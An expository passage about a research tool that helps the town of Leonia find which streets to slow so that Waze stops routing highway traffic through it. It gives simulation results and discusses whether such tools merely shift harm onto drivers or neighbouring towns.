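Kulynych and colleagues also designed a tool for towns troubled by Waze, an app that finds drivers the fastest route. When the highway near Leonia, New Jersey, is congested, Waze sends traffic through the town. Leonia tried closing its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. The researchers looked instead for the cheapest set of streets to slow down, for example with speed bumps or lower limits. If t* is the time the journey takes on the highway, the problem is to

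minimise the total cost of the streets changed, subject to every route through town taking at least t*.

They used street length as the cost, and assumed that Waze routes drivers through the town whenever that is quicker. In their simulation, Waze began sending drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could increase a street's driving time by up to 25%, it could keep the traffic out until the highway slowed to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75%, it could keep the traffic out until the highway slowed to 19 miles per hour.

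The strongest argument for such tools is that the people harmed know what the harm is and do not have to persuade the company. But the people using the tools are not accountable to anyone else they affect. The calculation for Leonia defines success as keeping Waze's drivers out, and leaves out the time those drivers lose and any effect on the next town along the highway. A wealthy suburb could use the same method to push traffic into a poor one. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may move a harm instead of removing it. A town that counters Waze's objective this way chooses its own objective without giving the drivers a say.
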